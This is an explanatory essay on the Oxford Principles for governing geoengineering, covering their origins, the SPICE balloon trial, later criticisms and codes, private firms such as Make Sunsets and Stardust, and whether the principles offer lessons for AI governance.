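# The Oxford Principles for geoengineering governance as an analogue for AI

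## What are the Oxford Principles, and how were they meant to work?

The Oxford Principles are five short principles for governing geoengineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate system to counteract climate change. Five academics sent them to a British parliamentary inquiry in December 2009, and a group of six explained them at length in a journal paper in 2013. In brief, the principles are that:

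1. Public bodies should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions about it.
3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish what they find.
4. Assessors independent of the researchers should examine its impacts.
5. Rules and institutions should be in place before anyone deploys a technique.

The Oxford Principles address how to keep public control over a powerful technology that is still in development and whose effects would cross borders. That problem makes them relevant to AI governance, although they contain nothing about artificial intelligence.

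### Two kinds of geoengineering

Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) takes carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and stores it, for example by planting forests, burying charcoal made from crop waste, or capturing the gas from the air chemically. Solar radiation modification (SRM) reflects some sunlight back to space. The best-understood SRM proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to imitate the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. In 2009 people still called SRM "solar radiation management". The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) favours the newer term because "management" might imply a degree of control that nobody has.

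Carbon dioxide removal (CDR) addresses the cause of warming. Solar radiation management (SRM) masks the warming but leaves the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans keep acidifying. SRM could act within months, and some early estimates made it cheaper than cutting emissions, which raised the prospect of one frustrated country going ahead alone. Once started, it also has to be kept up, because the reflective particles soon fall out of the air. If operators stopped replacing them, the climate would return to roughly its unmasked state within one or two decades, a rapid rebound that climate scientists call the termination effect.

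Whether a technique is classed as CDR or SRM does not show how dangerous it is. Fertilising the ocean to grow plankton is CDR, yet it could do ecological harm across borders. Painting roofs white counts as SRM but would affect almost nobody in other countries. This variety helps explain why the principles contain so little detail.

### The inquiry and the authors

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Geoengineering the climate* on 1 September 2009. The report's main message was that cooling the planet would require geoengineering unless efforts to cut emissions became much more successful, according to the Society's *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009). The report also called for policy processes to deal with the governance problems, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up that recommendation. According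 to the committee's *The Regulation of Geoengineering* (2010), its members had already looked at the subject in an earlier report on engineering, and the chairman of the equivalent US House committee had suggested that the two committees coordinate their work on some topic. Little time remained before the end of the Parliament, so they chose a short inquiry into regulation and called for evidence on 5 November 2009.

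*Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009), a five-page submission dated 10 December, introduced the principles. Its five signatories were Steve Rayner, who studied science and society at Oxford; Catherine Redgwell, an international lawyer at University College London; Julian Savulescu, an Oxford ethicist; Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist of risk at Cardiff; and Tim Kruger, who directed the Oxford Geoengineering Institute and worked on a technique for making the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide. Rayner and Redgwell had sat on the Royal Society's working group. Clare Heyward, of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, joined the five signatories to write *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013), a much fuller account.

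*Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, the University of Oxford's own case study of the research's influence, gives a slightly different account. It traces the principles to a workshop "early in 2010" and lists two more authors, Javier Lezaun and Linsey McGoey, neither of whom signed the memorandum or the 2013 paper. The date cannot be right for the original drafting, because the signed text is from December 2009 and committee members were putting the principles to witnesses at a hearing on 13 January 2010.

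### What the authors presupposed

Rayner and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible, and named two main presuppositions: that at least some research into geoengineering should take place, and that both research and any deployment must be subject to governance. The second is hard to dispute, but the first was contested in 2009, mainly because of moral hazard, the worry that geoengineering research would make governments less concerned about cutting emissions.

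In the preamble to the memorandum, Rayner and colleagues made the case for research. They argued that refusing to study the techniques would not make anyone less likely to resort to them in a climate emergency, and would only mean that a desperate government chose among them without knowing which carried the least risk. They added that research does not lead inevitably to deployment, and that no empirical evidence showed research undermining emissions cuts. The lack of evidence offered little reassurance, because the field was so new that there had been little research whose effects could be measured. In 2013 they listed moral hazard among the public's concerns and did not repeat the claim about evidence.

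### Public good and private firms

Principle 1 is that geoengineering should be regulated as a "public good". National or international public bodies would regulate it in the public interest, whoever carries it out. In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish, but "The Oxford Principles" uses the term more loosely. All of humanity, including future generations, has an interest in a stable climate, so regulation should promote the general good.

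"The Oxford Principles" leaves open what counts as the general good, but sets out some candidates. One is that everyone must benefit equally. Another, the Pareto standard, allows benefits to differ as long as nobody ends up worse off. A third, the Kaldor-Hicks standard, allows some people to lose if the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. The choice of standard could determine whether a programme is acceptable. The Royal Society describes a modelling study in which particles injected only over the northern hemisphere pushed the tropical rain belt southwards, and parts of Niger, Mali and neighbouring countries lost 60 to 100 per cent of their plant productivity. Such a programme fails the Pareto standard, but it could pass Kaldor-Hicks if the gains elsewhere were large enough, even if nobody in the Sahel were compensated. Kaldor-Hicks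 is very unlikely to be the paper's preferred reading, since its account of Principle 5 includes a mechanism for compensating people harmed by deployment, but the paper does not rule it out.

Principle 1 allows private firms to deliver a technique and suggests that governments may want to encourage them, for speed and efficiency, but some witnesses at the Commons hearing took it for a rejection of private enterprise. The five authors sent the committee a second memorandum in February 2010 to correct this and to explain that their concern was patents. They argued that a firm hoping for a patent has reason to work in secret and hide bad results. Lobbying by patent-holders could lock society into a poor technology, and overlapping patents could let owners charge for methods the world needs. The authors granted that patents attract investment, and thought that ordinary patent rules might do no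 harm for something like biochar. But they pointed to the Human Genome Project, where investment stayed high although the scientists involved had decided against patenting the sequence.

Sir David King, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that carbon capture from air or sea would need private companies to take it from research to market, and that companies might not invest without protection for their inventions. In 2013, Rayner and colleagues partly addressed this concern. They adopted a presumption against exclusive control of geoengineering technology by private individuals or corporations, but allowed intellectual property, with restrictions where fair access requires them. Some inventions might be left unpatented, but this was not expected in every case.

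### Participation and consent

Principle 2 requires researchers, wherever possible, to notify and consult the people their research affects, and ideally to obtain their prior informed consent. Who those people are depends on the technique. The Oxford Principles say that capturing carbon dioxide from the air and burying it inside one country probably requires agreement only at local or national level, while putting particles into the stratosphere probably requires global agreement.

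The value at stake is legitimacy, which Rayner and colleagues tied to the "all affected" principle in democratic theory. Under this principle, people affected by a decision should have a say in making it. They acknowledged the well-known problem that somebody has to decide what counts as being affected. If only material effects count, a computer simulation affects nobody, and more people are affected as experiments move outdoors and grow larger. If offence to moral or cultural beliefs also counts, even a simulation might affect millions of people, and the decision becomes unmanageable. They did not choose between these definitions, but they insisted that researchers consider everyone whom an outdoor experiment might directly affect, because companies and governments have so often put hazardous facilities in poor districts or poor countries.

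"The Oxford Principles" also leaves open what consent involves, and describes three forms of it. In some settings, people reveal their consent through their market behavior. In others, they expect to give it explicitly, with full information. In some political cultures, consent is hypothetical: people who accept an authority as legitimate count as consenting to its decisions, even those they dislike. The paper allows all three forms out of deference to cultural differences. This has a serious drawback, because under hypothetical consent, a government with an accepted claim to rule could approve an experiment on its own territory without asking any residents and still say that it had met Principle 2.

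The committee supported the principle but thought the explanatory text should spell out what consultation means and whether affected people could veto a test. Three years later, Rayner and colleagues answered that settling the veto question in advance was neither possible nor desirable.

### Disclosure without a security exception

The third principle is the most demanding as written. It requires researchers to disclose their plans completely and publish all their results, including negative ones, for computer models and laboratory work as much as for field tests. It was written with drug companies in mind, some of which had withheld the results of unfavourable trials when seeking licences. "The Oxford Principles" also gives a moral reason for disclosure, separate from catching errors. Telling people about decisions that concern them acknowledges their moral status, even where they have no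 vote, and withholding that information leaves them open to exploitation or, at best, disrespectful paternalism.

Rayner and colleagues wrote that there should be no exceptions for national security. Jason Blackstock had given a practical reason for this as a witness at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry. He said that classified SRM research would convince other countries that someone was seeking unilateral control, and could set off a series of other secret programmes.

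Openness carries a risk, because published methods can help people with bad intentions. Rayner and colleagues considered this risk using the case of two papers, submitted to *Nature* and *Science*, that described a mutated form of the H5N1 bird flu virus. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity at first recommended removing key details of the methods and results, for fear that terrorists would use them or that the strains would escape by accident. After a public controversy, the board supported publishing revised papers with the full methods and results. Rayner and colleagues concluded that it was too early to let dual-use worries override transparency, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions.

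The case does not clearly support the rule. A burden of proof is one that advocates of secrecy can sometimes meet, but a ban on security exceptions gives them no such chance, and both positions appear within a few sentences of each other. The board also reversed itself only after seeing revised manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, and it judged that these particular papers were safe enough to print. Its decision supports a strong presumption of openness, with someone checking the exceptions, much better than it supports having no exceptions at all.

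### Independent assessment

Under Principle 4, a body independent of the researchers assesses the environmental, social and economic impacts of their work. Where effects may cross borders, a regional or international body does so. The assessors must look in particular for lock-in, where a society can no longer easily give up a technology. The termination effect would lock a society into aerosol injection for physical reasons. Operators could switch off carbon-capture machines without any such effect, but the machines cost so much to build that their owners would press to keep them running.

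"The Oxford Principles" calls for independent assessment so that it will be impartial, but doesn't settle whether scientific members need only declare their interests or whether the body must include lay people. It also leaves open which impacts to assess and how much investigation is enough before research may go ahead. It passes on a suggestion from the physicist David Keith and colleagues that one team develop a technology while a "red team" searches for its flaws, as the military and builders of secure computer systems do. A red team is good at finding technical faults. But if its members come from the same small field, they may share their colleagues' belief that the work is worth doing, and a lay member might be the one to question it.

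### Governance before deployment

Principle 5 says that any decision about deployment should wait until robust governance structures are in place, and that these should use existing rules and institutions wherever possible. The principle does not recommend deployment, and it applies equally to a decision never to deploy.

Research can be hard to distinguish from deployment. Rayner and colleagues observed that, to find out whether some techniques work, scientists might need a test so large and so long that it would amount to deployment. The climate varies so much naturally that the effect of a small test would be hard to detect. The Royal Society estimates that confident detection of SRM's effect on regional surface temperatures might take decades. Meanwhile, Rayner and colleagues expected, people would blame a large test for any unusual weather that coincided with it, such as floods in Pakistan.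 The governance structures for deployment would therefore have to exist before the largest experiments, even if the experimenters called them research.

*The Oxford Principles* calls for governance structures that can be held to account through participation, disclosure and independent assessment, with a right to appeal decisions and the compensation mechanism already mentioned. Some techniques might need new international agreements. The paper does not specify how robust the structures must be or who would judge this. In *Early Geoengineering Governance*, Heyward, Rayner and Savulescu later defended a version that requires attention to legal, social and ethical implications before a project starts as well as before deployment.

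### Why the authors kept them abstract

A reader may reasonably complain that the principles settle very little, as an editorial in *Nature* roughly did in 2012. Rayner and colleagues replied that the principles were deliberately abstract. Rules that suit a forest do not suit a stratospheric spraying programme, and in 2013 most of the techniques barely existed. Rayner and colleagues compared their principles with legal ones such as due process, which courts must respect but interpret case by case. A rule against clinical negligence is also useful even though it cannot list every negligent act in advance. The practical test was whether researchers could explain coherently, at each stage, how they had interpreted and followed the principles.

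Medicine supplied the closest model. The Belmont Principles of 1979 (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) came from a US commission on the protection of human research subjects. They are as general as the Oxford Principles, and according to Rayner and colleagues the US government never formally adopted or endorsed them. But they became a reference point for institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether research on people may proceed. Rayner and colleagues called this a partial analogy. The Belmont Principles had influence because boards with power over research needed something to reason from, and geoengineering had no comparable boards. *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance* (Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2026) draws mainly on medicine's institutions, and recommends expert oversight groups and specialised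 ethics committees to review proposals.

Abstraction was also part of an answer to the control dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its effects, but by the time the effects are plain, it is so embedded that changing it is expensive and disruptive. Rayner and colleagues thought the dilemma could be overcome because, although nobody can predict a technology's final form, people can recognise features that make it hard to reverse. They listed heavy capital costs, long lead times, hubristic claims about performance, and uncontrolled release into the environment, a feature that a British royal commission had added when studying nanoparticles. Regulators who watch for these signs can act early, starting with loose rules and tightening them step by step as knowledge grows.

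"Overcome" seems too strong. The list helps to identify which technologies will be hard to withdraw, and it works quite well for geoengineering. Air capture is capital-intensive, and aerosol injection is uncontrolled release by design. The list does not reveal what the harms will be, but it gives a reason to examine reversibility closely before each step, and the procedures in "The Oxford Principles" were designed to do that.

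### Research protocols and stage-gates

Before each stage of a project, the researchers write a research protocol explaining how they will meet each of the five principles. The project must pass a review, called a stage-gate, before it moves to the next stage. The stages run from the first idea through computer simulation, laboratory experiments, outdoor experiments and field trials to any deployment.

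At each gate, a competent third party questions the protocol. Rayner and colleagues insisted that this reviewer must have authority to withhold approval until satisfied that the design meets the principles and that the team will carry it out competently and conscientiously. The reviewer can also demand measures to reduce risk, help to arrange liability for possible damage, and ask whether the step is reversible. More detailed criteria may come from outside. As an example, Rayner and colleagues cited a framework for deciding whether a proposed ocean fertilisation project is legitimate research, adopted in 2010 by the parties to the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea.

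The appropriate reviewer depends on how much is at stake. For computer modelling, a university ethics committee might be enough, and a legal regime would be "regulatory overkill". Outdoor experiments might need review by the public body that funds them or by an independent panel. Some arrangements divide the work. When the European Union reviews genetically modified organisms, an expert body gives scientific advice, and the European Commission and member states then decide on legal authorisation. If an experiment could have effects across borders, the review should include representatives of every country it might affect. The authors considered voluntary rules inadequate for large field tests.

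Suppose a university team wants to study a new particle for stratospheric injection. Before running any models, the team writes a protocol that covers who will own the results, whom it will inform, how it will publish runs in which the particle fails, who will independently check the impacts, and what governance would have to exist before anyone used the method. An ethics committee approves the protocol or sends it back. If the models look promising and the team wants to release a small plume outdoors, it needs approval for a second protocol, this time from a funder or panel, and people living near the site now count among those affected. A trial large enough to disturb another country's weather would need a third review, in which that country takes part.

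"The Oxford Principles" describes how general rules would grow out of this practice. Protocols would first act as a code of conduct for scientists and research councils. Other institutions would then adopt and adapt whatever worked, and legislators would turn some of it into law where necessary. An early trial of the method was a British project called SPICE, whose reviewers had used a stage-gate to postpone an outdoor test.

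*The Oxford Principles* proposes building governance from the bottom up, with legislation tending to come last. Universities and public funders can control research because researchers need their money or good opinion. A company with its own capital needs neither, so it can proceed without their approval until legislators act. Representatives of affected countries are to take part in the international review, but the paper does not specify whether one country's objection would be enough to stop an experiment. For stratospheric injection, the affected countries could be all of them.

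## Did the principles change how geoengineering was governed?

Most later proposals for governing geoengineering research cite the Oxford Principles or borrow from them, but no government has turned them into law. The principles' influence has come through research funders and scientific societies, which can set conditions only for people who want their money or approval.

### Parliament and the government's reply

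The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 18 March 2010, three months after receiving the memorandum. It endorsed the five principles as a guide for research, but asked for more detail on several of them. Under Principle 1, it wanted definitions of "public good" and "public interest". John Virgoe, a specialist in geoengineering governance, had asked the committee which public this meant, since some populations might gain from a warmer climate and object to cooling it. Under Principle 4, it wanted the text to define impacts, set out agreed ways of assessing them, and settle whether and how compensation should be assessed and paid. It thought disclosure should be unqualified, and added that anyone running a test should also publish the relevant modelling.

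The committee thought the principles would mainly help with a "top-down" international framework, and it urged the British government to press for one through the UN. Rayner and colleagues, who wrote the principles, later said they expected rules to grow out of researchers' practice. The committee added four aims to the original five principles: decisions should follow the best scientific evidence, including social science; regulators should be able to respond rapidly; the rules should be flexible enough to cover new techniques; and nobody should use geoengineering for military purposes. It declined to add the precautionary principle, partly because doing so might halt small tests by the countries that obey the rules.

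The new coalition government replied in September. In the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010), ministers welcomed the work on the principles but said that the details "require more in-depth discussion". They agreed that researchers should be as open as possible, but listed commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality as grounds for withholding data. The committee had wanted no exceptions. Ministers "broadly" agreed with Principle 5 and applied it to large-scale field research as well as deployment, which goes a little further than the original wording. They took no position on patents, or on whether affected people could veto a test.

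The University of Oxford gave a much stronger account of this reply in its case study, claiming that the government had accepted the principles "as government policy". It wrote the case study for a national exercise that rewards universities for showing that their research had effects outside academia. As evidence, Oxford quoted a sentence in which ministers "welcome" the committee's suggestions as a basis for future regulation, but it cut the word "however". In the original, that sentence comes straight after a statement that inter-governmental action would be premature "before governance principles have been agreed". Ministers evidently did not think the principles had been agreed yet, and elsewhere in the reply they said they were still developing their policy on geoengineering. Oxford also credited the government with recommending the five principles and four additions as the basis for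 international regulation, but the committee made that recommendation.

### The Asilomar conference

Later in March 2010, more than 150 scientists, engineers, lawyers and others met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had drawn up safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. Rayner presented the principles there. Participants "generally endorsed" them, according to the Oxford Martin School, citing a report in *The Economist*. That probably describes participants' general opinion, not a formal decision. The Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, a press release from the organisers, attributes the conference statement to the scientific organising committee and mentions participants who wanted to sign it afterwards.

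In its report that November, the committee made five recommendations and acknowledged a particular debt to the Oxford Principles. The two sets overlap on collective benefit, openness, public involvement and regular assessment. But *Nature*, in a news story, judged that the conference's effort to agree on guiding principles had "largely failed". Rau (2012), in *More SPICE*, circulated that story and a *Nature* editorial to a geoengineering mailing list. The two assessments could both be right, since the participants could have approved of general principles without agreeing on binding rules.

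### SPICE

The first practical test of a stage-gate in this field came in Britain in 2011. Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, or SPICE, was a £1.6 million publicly funded project that consisted mostly of modelling and other indoor work. The controversial part was a plan to test a possible delivery system for stratospheric particles by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground and spraying it into the air. The water would not have affected the climate.

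One of the funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, required the team to pass a stage-gate review before the trial. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described the process in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The review panel, which Macnaghten chaired, assessed whether the team had met five criteria: it had identified and managed the risks, ensured that the trial complied with regulations, planned how to explain the project clearly, considered future uses and their impacts, and found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought. In June 2011 the panel found that the team had met the first two criteria and needed to do more on the other three. Environmental groups were campaigning against the trial by then, and in September the council postponed it to allow more consultation.

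The council held back the SPICE trial because the team had not adequately dealt with what it might lead to, even though the panel had no serious worry about the physical safety of spraying water. The council had the authority to do this because it was funding the work. But the panel's five criteria were the funder's own and did not simply restate the Oxford Principles, so SPICE is better evidence for stage-gates than for the principles.

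In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cancelled the trial before it began, citing concerns about intellectual property, public engagement and the lack of a governance regime. Watson told *Nature* that a patent application was a decisive factor. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, had applied for a patent on the technology with Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE began. Some team members had only recently learned of the application. Hunt and Davidson said they had been open about it before the project was funded, and *Nature* reported no suggestion that they had acted improperly. Hunt blamed a clash of cultures between engineers, who routinely patent things, and climate scientists, who distrust patents.

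Josh Horton, replying to Rau on the mailing list, argued that the dispute was about whether someone had broken the funder's rules on declaring a patent application, and did not show that patents and SRM research are incompatible. That seems right, but the Oxford Principles had warned the Commons about this sort of problem in 2010, and the five criteria at the SPICE stage-gate did not cover it. A research protocol of the kind the Principles proposed in 2013 would have had to cover who owned the technology, so everyone might have learned of the application much earlier.

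### Four criticisms

The week after the cancellation, the editorial in *Nature* called the Oxford Principles "excellent" but "vague", and said they could not guide specific experiments in such a broad field. It called for geoengineers to draft detailed, practical steps and for regulation to be working before experiments began. Rayner and colleagues replied in 2013 that the principles were deliberately abstract and that research protocols would supply the detail. SPICE partly supports both sides. A panel did turn general concerns into criteria it could apply to a hose and a balloon, but it needed a funder to write and enforce them.

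The principles' breadth also caused the opposite problem. A supporter of biochar, charcoal that locks carbon into soil, pointed out to Rau's mailing list that people were running hundreds of biochar tests a year with no special governance and hardly any objections. He proposed exempting from Principle 5 any carbon-removal method with a long history of other uses that pays for itself in other ways and could harm only the person using it. Rayner and colleagues would presumably reply that the principles call for light rules in such a case rather than an exemption.

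Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, objected in 2013 to describing geoengineering as a global public good. He argued that stratospheric aerosol injection does not fit the economists' definition. Even if the definition is stretched, he argued, the label misleads because it makes a technique that could badly harm some people sound like a benefit to everyone, and makes questions of justice look like details to settle later. David Morrow answered in 2014 that a public good in the economists' sense need not be good for everyone, and that a change to the climate counts as one because nobody can escape it. The Oxford authors have a simpler defence, which is that Principle 1 is about regulating in the public interest and does not assume that geoengineering is beneficial. Gardiner's complaint about the wording still has some force, because the committee and several of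 its witnesses also struggled with the phrase.

Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière took the argument further in 2018 by proposing ten Tollgate Principles to replace the Oxford Principles. They thought the Oxford Principles were mostly about procedure and left out too much of the ethics, particularly justice, respect and legitimacy. Their first principle would have geoengineering administered by or for a "global, intergenerational and ecological public", which includes future people and the natural world. Other principles require decision-makers to have proper authority and to respect ethical norms that apply outside geoengineering.

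The gap they identified is real. A government could consult the public, publish its results, commission an independent assessment and set up an agency, and then run a programme that dried out other people's farmland. Whether this would violate the Oxford Principles depends on the meaning of "public good", which the principles leave open. In 2013 their drafters invited others to revise or add to them. The Tollgate Principles give a reviewer more grounds for objection, but they also require more agreement about justice before anyone can apply them. *Beware the Toll dodgers* (Gardiner and Obst, 2026) defends them against people who would dismiss ethics-centred approaches.

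The last objection is that singling out geoengineering research is unfair, because plenty of other research is risky and nobody asks it to meet a special set of principles. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, traces this objection to a 2015 paper by Clare Heyward, who co-wrote the 2013 account of the Oxford Principles. McKinnon answers that SRM research could commit future people to deployment, which would expose them to a catastrophe if war, sabotage or a natural disaster interrupted it. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should take precautions, even without exact probabilities, when the possible losses are massive and when they understand how the losses would happen and can see the conditions for them building up.

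She argues that if SRM research meets that test, self-regulation under codes like the Oxford Principles is too weak, and governance must include the power to slow or shut down a research programme. In her view, no kind of research should be exempt in advance, even computer modelling. She does not want a moratorium, and she treats whether any particular research meets the test as an empirical question. Her argument only partly answers the charge of unfairness, because her reason for governing SRM research strictly would also apply to any other research that could lock society into something dangerous.

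### What later codes kept

In *From informal to formal governance of solar radiation management*, Brent, Simon and McDonald (2025) examined whether voluntary principles could become the basis for domestic law and formal research rules. They compared ten sets of principles published between 2009 and 2022, and summarised the results in SRM360's *Can Formal SRM Governance Be Built From Informal Principles?*. The Oxford Principles are the oldest. Three of the nine later sets endorse them, including a 2021 report from the US National Academies. The Tollgate Principles endorse them in part, four other sets refer to them, and a 2011 plan from the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington neither endorses nor refers to them.

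Brent and her co-authors distilled 29 principles from the ten sets. Support for some of them was unanimous, but it thinned out for several of the measures that would let somebody stop a project:

| Element | Sets that include it (out of ten) |
|---|---|
| Governance of research as well as deployment | 10 |
| Transparency and access to information | 10 |
| Public participation processes | 10 |
| Preventing negative commercial influences | 9 |
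| Stage-gates | 8 |
| Public participation in approving projects | 6 |
| Exit ramps (ways to wind a project down) | 6 |
| Moratorium on some activities | 4 |

The agreement between the sets of principles is also less impressive than it looks, because later authors read and built on the earlier sets, and most authors worked at institutions in OECD countries.

The shared principles leave out details that a legal duty would need. All ten sets call for public participation, but none specifies whom researchers must consult, at what stage, by what method and for which activities. It is also unclear when a project needs consent and what form the consent should take. Stage-gates need explicit criteria, or they may work as moratoria that nobody has openly decided on. The voluntary sets also lack mechanisms for oversight and accountability. The Commons committee had asked for much of this detail in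 2010, including what consultation meant and whether affected people could block a test.

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, published another ethical framework in October 2024, too late for the comparison. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) identifies two differences from most earlier work. First, under the AGU's framework, modelling and laboratory research can carry political risks similar to those of outdoor experiments, whereas the Oxford authors had thought a university ethics committee might be enough for a computer model. Second, the framework makes climate justice an explicit part of choosing research goals and calls for ethicists to take part, which brings it closer to Gardiner and Fragnière's position. Legal Planet expected an early test in Britain, where two public bodies were about to fund SRM research. One of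 them, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had promised a committee to oversee field experiments but had not made clear how it would work.

The latest attempt to turn principles into practice is the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, which AGU and three partner organisations announced on 24 February 2026, with a launch planned for July (AGU, 2026). The partners intend to write a charter and run a public register where research teams disclose their plans, funding, conflicts of interest and consultation. Teams could get an independent scientific review if no agency already provides one. The partners also plan guidance on liability and intellectual property, and expect researchers to seek free, prior and informed consent where their work involves Indigenous peoples. ARIA, the largest public funder of SRM research, said it would work towards becoming the first institution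 to adopt the platform's practices.

The platform would supply much of the detail that *Nature* and the Commons committee found missing, but not the power to withhold approval, which Rayner and colleagues had insisted a reviewer should have. DSG, one of the partners, describes the platform in *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform* as voluntary and "not a regulator", and institutions can pick the tools that suit them. A funder such as ARIA could fill the reviewer's role by making the platform's practices a condition of its grants, but only for the teams it funds.

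### Companies outside the system

Private companies do not need those grants. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. Its founder launched the first balloons from Mexico in 2022 without asking the government, and in January 2023 Mexico said that it would prohibit such experiments. The company publicises its launches and has been fairly open about what it does, but it did not wait for anyone's consent, so it comes much closer to meeting Principle 3 than Principle 2. It may run out of money before regulators stop it. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

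Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious challenge because it has far more money. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Selling only to governments would leave the decision to deploy in public hands, and Principle 1 allows private firms to deliver a technique. But when Stardust announced its main funding round in October 2025, it had not disclosed what its particle was made of and said it would do so later. In 2010, the Oxford authors feared that patents would lead to a situation close to this one, in which a firm develops the technology in private, owns it, and has a financial reason to persuade governments that they need it.

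Voluntary codes cannot compel either company to act. Some American states have passed binding laws, but not the graduated kind that Rayner and colleagues hoped would grow out of good practice. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned the release of substances into the air to alter the weather or sunlight, which rules out careful university experiments as well as commercial ones. Some of the field's discussions still take place in private. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (November 2026) describes a closed meeting where researchers, advocates and funders discussed deliberate intervention in the climate.

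## Who has compared geoengineering with AI, and does the comparison hold?

No AI governance framework appears to be modelled on the Oxford Principles. Several writers have compared geoengineering with AI without relying on the Principles. When AI rules call for disclosure or independent assessment, as the Principles do, the similarity is therefore not evidence that the Principles influenced them.

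Similar ideas about governing geoengineering and AI can easily have separate origins. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) considered how to govern machines far more capable than people. They argued that everyone would bear the risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who had never heard of AI, and that fairness would entitle her to a share of the benefits. They proposed that policymakers consider compensating people for exposure to a risk, especially where people could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead. The Oxford Principles paper also called for compensation, for people harmed by deployment, but the later paper does not list it among its references.

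The two fields also have some common origins. The University of Oxford describes the Principles as distilling a decade of research on frontier technologies, including public attitudes to GM foods, nanomaterials and human enhancement. The Oxford authors' closest model was medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observed that statements of AI ethics had converged on principles very like medicine's.

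Geoengineering may be indirectly linked to AI governance through SPICE, the British balloon project. Its stage-gate helped to shape an academic framework for "responsible innovation". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists principles of responsible innovation among the sources of recent AI governance initiatives, but does not trace them back to geoengineering.

### Baum's dilemma

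Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compared geoengineering and AI directly in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). He asked whether people should use a technology that could greatly improve human life but might fail so badly that civilisation would not survive. His two contemporary examples were stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By contrast, Baum thinks people should generally pursue sustainable design, nuclear fusion and space colonisation.

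The dilemma describes both cases fairly well, but the consequences of going without the technology differ. Without SRM, people face damage from warming, which grows as emissions continue, so the case for taking the risk could strengthen every decade. Without AI, they mostly miss out on benefits they do not yet have, such as new medicines. A government could therefore reasonably accept a risk with SRM and refuse a similar one with AI.

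### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when several parties can each take a step that affects all of them. They showed that even if every party cares only about the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best.

Suppose that five governments could each spray particles into the stratosphere, and that spraying would do more harm than good. Each government studies the question independently and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to spray. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one sprays. With ten governments, the chance rises to 89 per cent. This can happen even if no government is reckless, because the most optimistic one can spray without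 the others' agreement and everyone is affected.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage parties from acting alone, and consider three models for putting it into practice. If the five governments conform to a majority vote, spraying only when at least three favour it, the chance of a mistake falls to about 6 per cent.

A veto creates the opposite problem. If spraying would do good, but each government has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful and any one of them can block it, there is a 67 per cent chance that it never happens. The Oxford Principles leave open whether one country's objection should stop an international experiment. This arithmetic favours a majority over a veto, although a country that expects to lose its rain has a claim to be heard however accurate the votes are. The figures also assume that governments err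 independently. If they all rely on the same few studies, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful.

The same calculation applies to five AI companies deciding whether to release a dangerous model, and a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw them. But the theory assumes altruists, whereas Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a race in which developers cut safety research and refuse to wait for tests because each wants to be first. Pooling evidence would help when a company had honestly misjudged the risk, but much less when it understood the risk and expected a rival to go ahead anyway.

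### Lessons from AI for SRM

The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a partner in the voluntary research platform announced in 2026, has looked for lessons for SRM in AI, rather than the reverse. Its series, introduced by Peterson and Nicholson (2026) in *When Governance Lags*, also draws on gene editing and carbon dioxide removal. They chose AI to illustrate how countries seek security and exercise restraint, and how governance struggles when several disruptive technologies develop at once. They also point out that technologies developing alongside SRM are changing the institutions and sources of information that its governance would depend on. They treat these comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction".

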